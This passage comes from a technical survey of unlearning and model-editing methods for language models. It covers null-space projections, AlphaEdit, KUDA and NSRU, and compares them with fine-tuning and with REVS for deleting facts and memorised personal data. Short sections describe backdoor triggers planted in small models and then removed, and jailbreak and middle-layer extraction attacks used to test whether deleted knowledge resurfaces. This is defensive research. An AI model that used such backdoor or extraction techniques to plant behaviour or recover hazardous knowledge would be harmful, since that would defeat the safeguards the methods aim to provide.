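The projector P keeps the part of an input that lies in the unused directions and removes the rest. A retained input k has no such part, so ΔPk is zero for any Δ.

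In a small example, a layer has two inputs, one output, and weights of 2 and 1. The only retained input is (1, 0), which gives an output of 2. This input uses only the first direction, so the constraint fixes the first weight and leaves the second free. The fact to delete has the input (0.6, 0.8), and deleting it means bringing its output from 2 to 0. Without the constraint, the smallest update that does this changes the weights by −1.2 and −1.6, which also reduces the retained output from 2 to 0.8. With the constraint, changing the second weight by −2.5 deletes the fact and keeps the retained output at 2.

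The more the two inputs overlap, the larger the change has to be. The last column below shows what happens to another fact, with input (0.8, 0.6) and an original output of 2.2, that nobody included in the retained examples:

| Input to forget | Its output before | Change in second weight | Retained output after | Output for the fact left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
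| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 2.2 | −7.9 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | None works | 2.0 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the input to forget is the same as the retained one, so exact protection makes deletion impossible. In the row above, deletion is still possible, but it requires a change so large that it badly damages the fact left out.

In a real layer, retained inputs usually outnumber the available directions, and hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero. Researchers therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below a threshold γ. The protection is then approximate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, give the bound

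$$\|\Delta P K_0\| \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta P\|$$

where both sides use the L2 norm. With γ = 0.01, the combined change in all the retained outputs is at most a tenth of the size of the weight change. That is little comfort if the weight change is huge, so some methods also penalise its size.

### AlphaEdit

MEMIT protects old facts only with a penalty. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, removed that penalty and confined the change to the null space of the old facts instead. AlphaEdit solves

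$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K_p holds the keys of facts from earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second discourages large changes, and the third protects the earlier edits, though only with a penalty. The solution is

$$\Delta P = R K_1^{\top} P\,(K_p K_p^{\top} P + K_1 K_1^{\top} P + I)^{-1}$$

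where R is again the difference between the values the layer should return and those it returns now. Fang and colleagues estimated K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and dropped every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01. P does not depend on the new facts, so they had to calculate it only once.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made 100 at a time, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on rephrased prompts, against 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. The neighbourhood score fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, 51.6% with MEMIT and 46.6% with fine-tuning. AlphaEdit did the least damage, but a loss of more than 20 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that other knowledge is safe. The loss doesn't contradict the mathematics, which covers only the sampled inputs. A neighbouring subject may be missing from the sample, or its input may lie partly in directions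 that the threshold counted as unused.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% on all four models they tested. They suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions. However, GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if it had no free directions left at 5,000, and they could not rule out a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits, which is better evidence that the protection fails as edits accumulate.

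They also found that AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2 2B, with an efficacy of 45.3%. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward part before adding it to the running vector, so the calculated change may not have its intended effect. The edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when their scores for efficacy and neighbouring facts matched the original paper's. The cause could be the editing or the published code.

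### KUDA: a looser projection for deletion

Overlap is a bigger problem when deleting information than when replacing single facts, because the forget set is often a whole subject, such as dangerous biology, that shares vocabulary and concepts with harmless material. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) point out in *KUDA* that a strict projection would hinder removal for this reason, so they loosen it.

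KUDA fine-tunes the second feed-forward matrix, the one that ROME and AlphaEdit change, in a few neighbouring layers:

1. Use causal tracing to find layers whose feed-forward parts contribute most to recalling facts.
2. Run the original model on a random sample of the retain set and average kkᵀ over the inputs k that reach each chosen matrix.
3. Build P from the directions whose singular values (here the same as eigenvalues) are below a threshold τ.
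4. Train with a loss that turns the model's internal vectors for unwanted text away from their original direction, plus a term that holds the vectors for retained text in place. Multiply each gradient by P before updating the weights.

To choose τ, the researchers make the forgetting loss very aggressive and lower τ until forgetting begins to fail, then choose a slightly higher value. In one example, forgetting failed at 0.001, so they chose 0.002. Because they set τ according to what forgetting requires, the retained facts get only as much protection as that value allows.

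On WMDP, they compared KUDA with several baselines, of which RMU was the strongest:

| Model and method | Accuracy on hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before deletion | 51.6% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, KUDA | 28.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, before deletion | 56.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, RMU | 35.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, KUDA | 27.1% | 68.9% |

The two methods are practically tied on Zephyr, the model on which RMU was developed, and KUDA is clearly ahead on Qwen3.

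On MUSE-News, KUDA lowered the score on questions about retained articles only from 55.0 to 53.1, while RMU lowered it to 39.0. But KUDA also lowered the score on questions about the deleted articles to 0.3, far below the 33.3 scored by a model that had never trained on those articles.

The paper tests two ways to bring the knowledge back. One emphasises keywords in the question, and the other stores the weights at 4-bit or 8-bit precision. With the first, the model still answered fewer questions about the deleted text than a model that had never seen that text. The second recovered nothing noticeable. The paper does not test relearning.

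### Projecting a low-rank update

LoRA, which BLADE also uses, changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. At rank 64, this change acts on only 64 input directions, but training determines which 64, and they can include any that retained facts depend on.

In June, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, added a projector to the product. Their method, NSRU, changes each matrix by

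$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A\,(I - U U^{\top})$$

where α/r is a fixed scale and the columns of U are the directions to protect. Because the projector is built into the update, the constraint holds for any A and B. Projecting the gradient, as KUDA does, is less secure. An optimiser such as Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which can tilt a projected gradient back towards protected directions.

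But NSRU protects few directions. It takes one vector from each retained example, at the last token of the prompt for TOFU and at the end of the text for WMDP. From these it finds the 128 most heavily used directions and protects enough of them to cover 90% of their combined squared length. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, this leaves at least 3,968 directions unprotected, and retained text certainly uses many of them.

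Training combines three losses. Another language model writes a safe reply to each unwanted question in advance, and the first loss trains the model to give that reply. The second uses gradient ascent to make the original answer less likely. The third, an ordinary loss on the retain set, preserves the rest of the model's knowledge.

Ju and colleagues removed information about ten TOFU authors from Llama 3.1 8B. Extraction strength fell from 0.957 to zero, while the ROUGE score on retained authors fell only from 0.980 to 0.963, compared with 0.465 for the best baseline. On WMDP, Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, and its MMLU score fell from 57.7% to 56.5%.

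NSRU's own results are good, but its lead over the baselines looks inflated. RMU left Zephyr with 23.0% on MMLU in the NSRU paper, which is worse than guessing, but with 56.9% in the KUDA paper, so the NSRU paper probably used poor settings for RMU. NSRU also scored only 0.0000014 on forget quality, far below the 0.05 threshold for meaningful forgetting, so the unlearned model's answers were easy to tell from those of a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten.

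The variant trained without gradient ascent matched the safe replies more closely than any other version. Its extraction strength was still 0.830, so it had learned to refuse but kept most of the answers.

Ju and colleagues also tried reformatted questions, translations and jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Jailbreaks raised accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from about 27% to 29.5% at most. The researchers did not try to read answers from the middle layers or test relearning.

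### One projector for a formula and for training

The November paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues uses the same projector in two methods, one for editing and one for fine-tuning. Both insert a square matrix, called an adapter, after the feed-forward part of several middle layers. The adapter starts as the identity matrix, so it initially changes nothing, and the rest of the model stays frozen. To find the retained directions, the researchers collect the feed-forward outputs for text related to the forget set and for general Wikipedia text. They count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01.

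For each token of an unwanted example, gradient descent finds an addition to the feed-forward output that makes the original answer more likely, much as ROME finds v\*. The adapter must then produce the exact opposite of the resulting vector. This pushes the model away from the original answer without specifying what it should say instead.

The first method, UUE, calculates the change to the adapter directly. It uses AlphaEdit's formula, with the opposite vectors as the new values, no earlier edits, and an adjustable penalty on the size of the change. The second, UUE-L, trains a low-rank change by gradient descent on the same kind of objective. UUE is therefore model editing and UUE-L is constrained fine-tuning, but they differ only in how they compute the change.

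They also perform alike. These are the results of removing two TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, deleted authors | ROUGE, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.003 | 0.521 | 0.953 | 0.929 |
| Never trained on the deleted authors | 1.000 | 0.499 | 0.438 | 0.932 |
| NPO | 0.007 | 0.513 | 0.696 | 0.892 |
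| RMU | 0.003 | 0.500 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| UUE | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| UUE-L | 0.042 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.924 |

UUE only just passes the 0.05 mark for forget quality. With ten authors to remove, both methods scored below 0.000001.

The method worked less well on WMDP. UUE cut Zephyr's average accuracy on hazardous questions from 54.5% to 35.4%, and UUE-L cut it to 34.5%, both well above guessing. Accuracy on MMLU subjects close to biology and cybersecurity fell from 60.8% to about 49%. Retained and unwanted inputs probably overlap most in these subjects, so the projector may have blocked some of the deletion while still allowing considerable damage to retained knowledge.

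Because the deletion is kept in an adapter, removing the adapter restores the original model without retraining. To prevent this, a developer who releases the weights would have to multiply each adapter into the matrix that precedes it. The paper reports tests of membership inference (trying to tell whether a text was in the training data), but no relearning test and no attempt to extract the deleted answers from the middle layers.

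### What the projection adds

All these methods combine the projector with a new forgetting loss, so their headline results do not show which of the two helped. Tests that remove the projector are more informative, and one of the best is in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They made LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that handles both images and text, forget what certain people look like. They fixed A to the directions that retained images use least and trained only B.

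The table compares accuracy or ROUGE scores, in per cent, with and without the projector. In the KUDA rows, a weighted retain loss replaces the projector.

| Test | Forget score without | Forget score with | Retain score without | Retain score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUDA's loss, WMDP | 28.60 | 27.40 | 52.48 | 55.50 |
| KUDA's loss, MUSE Books | 31.67 | 32.48 | 55.95 | 63.11 |
| RMU's loss, WMDP | 28.17 | 27.45 | 51.85 | 51.22 |
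| RMU's loss, MUSE Books | 30.92 | 34.58 | 58.37 | 53.60 |
| LLaVA, questions about images | 32.2 | 29.6 | 43.2 | 45.0 |

The projector's benefit depends on the forgetting loss used with it. It clearly helped retention with KUDA's own loss, but with RMU's loss it made little difference on WMDP and made both scores worse on MUSE Books.

Wang, Niu and colleagues also tried random directions in place of the least-used ones. The forget score was 32.4% and the retain score 43.6%, about the same as with no constraint. The small gain from the least-used directions therefore came from which directions were chosen, not just from having fewer of them.

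For NSRU, replacing the projected update with standard LoRA lowered the ROUGE score on retained authors from 0.963 to 0.902. Keeping the projector but dropping the retain loss lowered the score to 0.297 and model utility to zero. Most of the protection evidently came from the retain loss, as one would expect when the projector removes so few directions from the update.

In the two-author test on Phi-1.5, Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced their projector with the identity matrix. Model utility and the retained ROUGE score dropped substantially for both UUE and UUE-L, and forget quality also fell. The threshold mattered much less. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered utility from 0.520 to 0.504 and brought almost no extra forgetting, while lowering it to 0.001 weakened forgetting slightly.

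### Protection for the sample

A cap on weight change needs no retained data and applies to every weight, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular fact will be preserved. The null-space constraint guarantees that the outputs for particular inputs will be preserved, but not for other inputs. In the two-dimensional example, a weight moved by 7.9 without affecting the retained output. A cap of 0.002 would have ruled out that change while permitting smaller ones that did affect the output.

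The constraint comes closer to the cap on added loss that Zhu and colleagues considered ideal, and it takes less computation to enforce. A null-space method runs the retained text through the model once, before training. For KUDA on Zephyr, this pass took under three minutes and finding the directions took about ten more, but causal tracing took over two hours.

If the protection were exact and covered every token of a text, it would preserve the model's final answer for that text. The first edited layer would produce its original outputs, so the next edited layer would receive its original inputs, and so on through the model. A threshold allows a small error at each layer, which later layers can enlarge. Methods that use one vector per example, such as NSRU, don't directly protect the other tokens.

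Everything else depends on how well the sample represents what the model should keep. Wang, Liu and colleagues reduced the number of Wikipedia passages in the retain set and found that utility held up at first, then deteriorated when few were left. Forgetting hardly changed, so a developer who checked only whether the deletion had worked would miss the damage. Fang, Zhang and colleagues found that results stayed close to the best after minor adjustments to τ, and that small random samples of a corpus of 61,000 texts gave nearly the same directions as larger ones. Using a small sample therefore saves computation, but anything missing from the corpus will also be missing from the sample.

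The constraint could also make a deletion more durable in one respect. Training on a retained input k changes a matrix only along k, and a null-space deletion acts only in directions at right angles to k. Further training on the sampled text therefore cannot directly undo the deletion in that matrix. It can still change other layers, which is one way that later fine-tuning weakened AlphaEdit's edits. Training on some of the deleted facts is a greater threat, because their inputs use the directions that the deletion changed. None of the four 2026 papers that use the constraint for deletion tested this.

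## Fine-tuning and editing compared again (2025 and 2026)

In the 2023 tests on GPT-J, ROME usually deleted facts better than norm-constrained fine-tuning. Later comparisons used newer editors and more facts at a time, and fine-tuning did better in some of them. But most of these studies did not limit how much the weights could change, so their results apply more to fine-tuning in general than to the 2020 norm-constrained method.

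### Deleting facts by teaching a refusal

Li and colleagues turned five editors into deletion methods by giving them a refusal, such as "I don't know", as the new answer. The editors were ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE. The last two suit long series of edits. GRACE stores its edits in a separate codebook. WISE keeps edited facts in a second "side memory", and a router sends each question to either that memory or the original weights.

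They compared the editors with gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and a method they label DPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) normally trains a model to prefer one answer to another, but this paper uses a simpler formula that trains the model on refusals and adds the ordinary loss on the retain set.

The facts came from two sources. Some were real-world facts that the models had learned in their original training, of which Li and colleagues deleted 40. Others concerned invented sales and employment contracts from a dataset called PISTOL, which the researchers first taught the models by fine-tuning. The table gives ROUGE scores on the deleted facts, which should be low, and then on the retained facts, which should be high:

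| Method | Llama 2 7B, real-world facts | Mistral 7B, real-world facts | Llama 2 7B, 20 contract facts | Llama 2 7B, 40 contract facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.93 |

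Before deletion, Llama 2 scored 0.82 on the real-world facts and 1.00 on the contracts. AlphaEdit gave the best result on the real-world facts. Gradient ascent, KL minimisation, ROME and MEMIT broke the model, reducing its retain scores to 0.04 or less.

Fine-tuning did better on the contracts. With 20 facts to delete, DPO kept a retain score of 0.86, while AlphaEdit's fell to 0.25. With 40, both methods destroyed the model's knowledge of the other contracts, and only gradient difference still gave a useful result. Li and colleagues suggest that editing methods work better on pretrained facts because they were designed to change them.

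AlphaEdit's lead on real-world facts varied with the model and the number of facts deleted. The researchers combine the two scores by subtracting the first from the second and adding 1, so a perfect deletion scores 2, while a broken or unchanged model scores about 1. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit scored 1.61 and gradient difference scored 1.32. On Mistral, gradient difference was ahead, with 1.52 against 1.40. When the researchers deleted 80 facts from Llama 2 instead of 40, AlphaEdit scored 1.64 and gradient difference scored 1.60.

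On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient difference deleted almost nothing, with a score of 0.97 on the facts it should have removed. AlphaEdit scored 0.52, so it also left much of the information in place. The paper lists one step size for gradient difference rather than one for each model, so poor tuning may explain its failure here.

How well the editors worked also depended on how the researchers applied them. ROME and MEMIT failed when they had to delete many facts one by one. Because all the deleted questions can share one refusal, Li and colleagues joined them in groups of five and gave each group a single "I don't know". With 80 facts, this raised ROME's combined score from about 1.0 to 1.62 and MEMIT's to 1.63, almost the same as AlphaEdit's. The original failures therefore came partly from the number of edits.

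Rephrasing the questions brought back some answers for every method that left the model usable. The score on deleted facts rose from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit, from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for DPO.

However, a model can refuse to state a fact that has not been removed from it. In WISE, for example, the original weights still hold every deleted fact, and anyone who downloads the model could skip the router and use those weights.

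The tokens of a deleted answer can also still rank high in the predictions of a model edited with AlphaEdit. After AlphaEdit deleted 20 contract facts from Mistral, the ROUGE score on them was only 0.05, but 47% of the tokens in the correct answers were still among the model's 100 most likely tokens. The figure was 81% with GRACE, which had deleted nothing. Li and colleagues did not try to read answers from the middle layers, and none of their fine-tuning methods had a norm constraint.

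Hossain and Kagal also found that editing could make models forget better than older unlearning methods in some settings, but most of their combinations of editor and target answer did not produce a model close to one never trained on the data. Deleting everything about a person is even harder. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) points out that when an editor handles several prompts about the same subject separately, the resulting weight changes often point in different directions. Fine-tuning on all the prompts together avoids at least that problem, because each step uses the whole batch.

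### Fine-tuning one fact at a time

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that researchers had misused fine-tuning as a baseline. In editing benchmarks, researchers usually trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next and never went back, so later facts could overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning shuffles all the facts and goes through them several times.

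To isolate the effect of the order, the researchers kept training on one example per step and changed only the sequence. They inserted 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B and measured how often the model gave the new answer. They also tracked its average score on five general tests, which was 57.26% before the edits:

| Variant | Limit on the change | New answers, one fact at a time | New answers, shuffled | General tests, one fact at a time | General tests, shuffled |
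|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | L-infinity cap, one layer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 14.96% | 23.47% |
| FT-M | One layer, no cap described | 75.30% | 99.70% | 28.30% | 39.30% |
| AdaLoRA | Low-rank change | 3.80% | 90.50% | 44.81% | 49.89% |
| RoseLoRA | Sparse low-rank change | 0.30% | 1.00% | 57.13% | 57.38% |

Shuffling made FT-M almost perfect at learning the new facts and greatly improved AdaLoRA. The model still lost much of its general ability with FT-M. Larger batches reduced that damage, probably because averaging over several facts makes each training step less erratic. They also slightly weakened results on rephrased questions.

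FT-L is the only variant that the paper describes as limiting how far each weight can move, and it learned nothing in either order. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its training on only the last token of the answer. A model trained this way on "New York City" would learn "City" but not "New York".

The researchers added an end-of-text marker to the target for every method so that the models would stop after the answer. If FT-L still trained only on the last token, it learned only to stop. This is another possible explanation for its score of exactly zero, and it would also fit the collapse in its general ability. In either case, the result shows a problem with this version of the baseline, not with a cap on weight change.

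The label "FT-L" is misleading too. Yang and colleagues attribute the method partly to Zhu and colleagues, but Zhu's 2020 experiments trained on all the changed facts together, in batches, over several rounds. Training on one fact at a time came from later editing research. Yang and colleagues did not run a fair test of the original idea, which would add an L-infinity cap to FT-M with shuffled batches.

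The criticism also mostly does not apply to the 2023 deletion tests on GPT-J. Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, so no later fact could overwrite an earlier one, and the answers were one token long. Their choice of layer and cap can still be questioned.

### Choosing the layer

Most earlier studies fine-tuned the layers that causal tracing had identified for ROME or MEMIT. Yang and colleagues instead tried 160 locations in Llama 3 8B. In each of the model's 32 layers, they separately trained the whole layer, the attention part, the feed-forward part, the feed-forward part's first matrix, and its second matrix.

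Tuning nearly any location taught the model the new facts, which fits the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing a fact does not show where to edit it. The side effects varied more: tuning early layers, roughly the third to the eighth, gave the best results on rephrased questions, while tuning single matrices in later layers did the least damage to general ability. The researchers chose the second feed-forward matrix of layer 22 for Llama 3, but the best choice was all of layer 23 for Mistral 7B and a matrix in layer 6 for Qwen2.5 7B.

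The resulting method, LocFT-BF, is constrained fine-tuning in the broad sense, because it limits which weights can change but not how far. The next table shows results after 3,000 zsRE edits: the share of new answers learned, the share given in response to rephrased questions, and the average score on general tests.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – / – / 57.26% | – / – / 44.82% |
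| MEMIT | 26.23% / 23.30% / 25.67% | 24.30% / 19.60% / 18.11% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50% / 40.57% / 54.71% | 3.30% / 3.00% / 15.13% |
| LocFT-BF | 98.97% / 75.83% / 57.04% | 98.93% / 49.57% / 42.73% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 98.47% / 87.57% / 40.44% | 96.43% / 87.40% / 16.07% |

In the last two rows, training all the weights gave better results on rephrased questions than training one location, but it severely damaged general ability, especially in Mistral. Training one location avoided nearly all of that damage. The two rows come from different software, but LocFT-BF also preserved general ability when the researchers ran it in the same software as full fine-tuning.

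AlphaEdit did better on CounterFact, where it learned 94.27% of the new answers in Llama 3 and gave the new answer to 39.90% of rephrased questions, compared with 99.73% and 33.23% for LocFT-BF. AlphaEdit and MEMIT, like ROME, train with random text before the prompt. When Yang and colleagues added such text to LocFT-BF's training, its score on rephrased questions rose to 50.93%, so part of ROME's earlier lead over fine-tuning on CounterFact may also have come from the random text.

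Fine-tuning also worked at a much larger scale. With 100,000 facts, Qwen2.5 72B learned 99.80% of the new answers and gave 57.60% of them when the questions were rephrased. Its average on the general tests fell only from 64.84% to 62.54%.

All of these tests involve inserting facts rather than deleting them. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the old answers remained extractable, and they replaced the usual test on neighbouring facts with general tests, which can miss damage to those facts. They propose handling each new request by adding it to the earlier ones and training again on the whole collection, so a company that deleted addresses this way would have to keep a file of the addresses people had asked it to erase.

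### Damage from many edits

A service with many users might receive thousands of deletion requests. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much general ability models keep after successive edits. They applied several editing methods to models including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, then measured general knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading.

Most editors did little harm in the first 20 edits, but one that alters individual "knowledge neurons" ruined the model in fewer than ten. After 20 edits, ROME soon caused a sharp decline, whereas PMET, a relative of MEMIT, preserved performance through hundreds of edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models responded to every input with an empty string or random characters.

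In tests on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models lost ability more slowly when edited with ROME, but size made little difference with MEMIT. Editing also weakened the models' safety somewhat, even after only dozens of edits.

These experiments made edits in sequence and did not compare them with fine-tuning, so they show a weakness of repeated editing but not that fine-tuning is better than a single large batch of edits. Yang and colleagues' results at 3,000 facts are better evidence for that, at least for inserting facts. None of these studies directly compared fine-tuning with editing on thousands of deletion requests.

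### Social security numbers and email addresses

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) report the clearest later test of norm-constrained deletion in *REVS*. They removed strings that Llama 3 8B and GPT-J could recite exactly. These were email and web addresses from the models' original training, and invented US social security numbers that the researchers had taught the models.

REVS is an editor that makes a string's tokens less likely without gradient descent. It treats each column of the second feed-forward matrix as a neuron and changes it in four steps:

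1. Find the layers where the unwanted token ranks high, then the strongly active neurons in them that promote it.
2. Multiply the neuron by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Lower the unwanted token's score.
4. Convert the scores back into a neuron and repeat until the token's rank is low enough.

An attacker needs the whole string, so each method had to suppress only the string's two rarest tokens. In an email address, these usually come from the person's name rather than the domain.

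The baselines included MEMIT, RMU, NPO with a KL penalty, the two defences from Patil and colleagues, and FT-L. Here FT-L is gradient ascent on the two tokens under an L-infinity cap, applied to the second feed-forward matrix in every layer. The researchers tuned the step size, the number of steps, and the cap, which ranged from 0.000001 to 0.01. This gave FT-L a better chance than in 2023, when researchers tested it on only one layer.

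It is unclear how much the cap protected the model. For social security numbers in Llama 3, the chosen cap was 0.000033, with a step size of 0.000000112 and ten steps. Ten Adam steps of that size would move a weight only about a thirtieth of the way to the cap, so the cap could matter only if the changes for many strings added up. The other settings have similar gaps, so the small step size may have protected the model more than the cap did.

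Ashuach and colleagues score a deletion by how far the two tokens have fallen in the model's ranking. A token in 40th place scores 40%, and one outside the top 100 scores 100%. They use the higher of the two scores, because the model needs both tokens to reproduce the string. The deletion score in the table below combines this measure with the share of other memorised strings that the model can still recite. For social security numbers, it also covers prompts that the method had not trained on. The resistance score combines results from stricter versions of the two middle-layer attacks from 2023 and from a third attack that adds random characters to the prompt.

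| Model and data | Method | Deletion score | Other strings kept | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, social security numbers | FT-L | 37.0% | 24.3% | 82.8% |
| | MEMIT | 24.7% | 22.7% | 55.2% |
| | REVS | 89.6% | 82.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, emails | FT-L | 50.3% | 49.3% | 64.8% |
| | MEMIT | 35.4% | 24.8% | 70.6% |
| | REVS | 62.4% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-J, social security numbers | FT-L | 40.0% | 39.3% | 78.3% |
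| | MEMIT | 78.1% | 84.2% | 93.5% |
| | REVS | 81.5% | 70.3% | 99.1% |
| GPT-J, emails | FT-L | 25.7% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| | MEMIT | 70.1% | 58.1% | 80.7% |
| | REVS | 80.7% | 69.0% | 83.5% |

REVS had the best deletion score in every case. Constrained fine-tuning lost heavily to MEMIT on GPT-J, consistent with the 2023 ranking, but beat it on the newer Llama 3, including on web addresses (28.0% against 17.5%).

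MEMIT's settings may explain part of the reversal. For social security numbers, the researchers edited six layers of GPT-J but only one layer of Llama 3. MEMIT also needs a subject, such as "Pierre Curie", and many sentences that contain an email address have no clear subject, so the researchers used the last characters of the prompt instead. Fine-tuning doesn't need a subject, so it is easier to apply to text that does not state a fact about a named subject.

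After FT-L had removed half the social security numbers from Llama 3, the model could recite only 24.3% of the others. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 61.05% to 60.99%, so a developer who checked only general benchmarks would have missed the damage. The other social security numbers stand in here for any similar information that the model should keep, although losing them may be welcome in practice.

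Reading the middle layers helped an attacker less than it had in 2023. On Llama 3, the tokens that FT-L had suppressed were no easier to find in any earlier layer than in the final output, for both emails and social security numbers. This may be because the model forms a memorised name in an email address later in its calculation than the answer to a factual question, but the researchers do not test that explanation. An attacker could still find many of the suppressed tokens among the top 100 in the final output.

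The resistance scores also overstate the protection. Before any deletion, Llama 3 already scored 96.8% on social security numbers for resistance to the attack based on changes between layers, so a high score against that attack is weak evidence of protection. The methods differed much more on the attack that reads likely tokens from each layer, where FT-L scored 63.9%, MEMIT 30.7% and REVS 98.9%.

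In all but one of the experiments on Llama 3, REVS gave a better balance between deletion and damage than FT-L across different settings. This is good evidence that an editor designed for deletion can beat tuned constrained fine-tuning, but not that general-purpose editors such as MEMIT can.

### Memorised text and weight removal

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with setting selected weights or neurons to zero, a more drastic localised change. They trained small models on number sequences or Wikipedia text after corrupting some of the examples. One corruption changed a few numbers or words at random. Another, called a backdoor, taught the model to repeat a fixed token whenever a trigger appeared.

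The researchers fine-tuned each model for five rounds on clean versions of the corrupted examples, on all the other training data, or on both. They did not limit how much the weights could change in any of these runs. Their best removal method, Balanced Subnet, learns which weights to delete and penalizes the choice of weights that the model needs for other text.

These are the results for models with four layers. The second figure is accuracy for number sequences (higher is better) and perplexity for Wikipedia text (lower is better).

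| Test | Before | Fine-tuning on clean examples | Fine-tuning on both | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, random changes | 34.7% recited, 97.0% | 0%, 87.8%, 3 s | 0%, 97.0%, 27 s | 0.1%, 96.1%, 6 s |
| Numbers, backdoor | 99.5% recited, 97.0% | 0%, 77.6%, 4 s | 0%, 97.0%, 27 s | 0%, 96.8%, 6 s |
| Wikipedia, random changes | 13.1% recited, 56.9 | 0%, 74.8, 5 s | 0%, 51.8, 3,650 s | 0%, 57.2, 93 s |
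| Wikipedia, backdoor | 100% recited, 63.2 | 0%, 79.9, 6 s | 0%, 57.9, 3,761 s | 0%, 71.9, 918 s |

The researchers conclude that methods that remove weights vastly outperform fine-tuning, but the table supports this only for speed. Fine-tuning on both sets of data removed all the memorised text and preserved quality at least as well as Balanced Subnet in every test. On Wikipedia text, this fine-tuning took about an hour, while Balanced Subnet took between 90 seconds and 15 minutes.

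Speed matters more for large models because their developers cannot easily repeat training on all the other data. Sakarvadia and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on their models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Balanced Subnet cut the share of memorised sequences that the model could reproduce from 89.3% to 6.5% in under four minutes, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7.

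*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) contains newer results for several of the same methods. Fine-tuning on both sets again removed all the memorised text. On number sequences with random changes, accuracy stayed at about 97%. Three quick methods that remove neurons also eliminated the memorised text but cut accuracy to between 60% and 75%. In the backdoor test, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 91.4%.

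Both studies count a sequence as memorised if the model completes it word for word when given its opening. This is a reasonable test for copyrighted text, but it would miss a model that could still state someone's address in a different sentence.

### The comparisons side by side

The table includes the 2023 deletion tests and the 2026 test in which Wang, Liu and colleagues used the same null-space projector for editing and fine-tuning. None of these comparisons included a relearning test, so the last column omits that gap and lists only the others.

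| Comparison | Task | Constraint on fine-tuning | Editor or removal method | Which did better | Also not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL | Delete single facts | Cap on each weight in one matrix | ROME, MEMIT | Usually ROME | Other caps and layers |
| Li and colleagues, real-world facts | Refuse to answer about 40 facts | None; some methods add a retain loss | AlphaEdit, WISE and others | AlphaEdit on Llama 2 and 3.1; gradient difference on Mistral | Extraction from middle layers |
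| Li and colleagues, contract facts | Refuse to answer about 20 or 40 facts | None; some methods add a retain loss | AlphaEdit, WISE and others | Fine-tuning, most consistently gradient difference | Extraction from middle layers |
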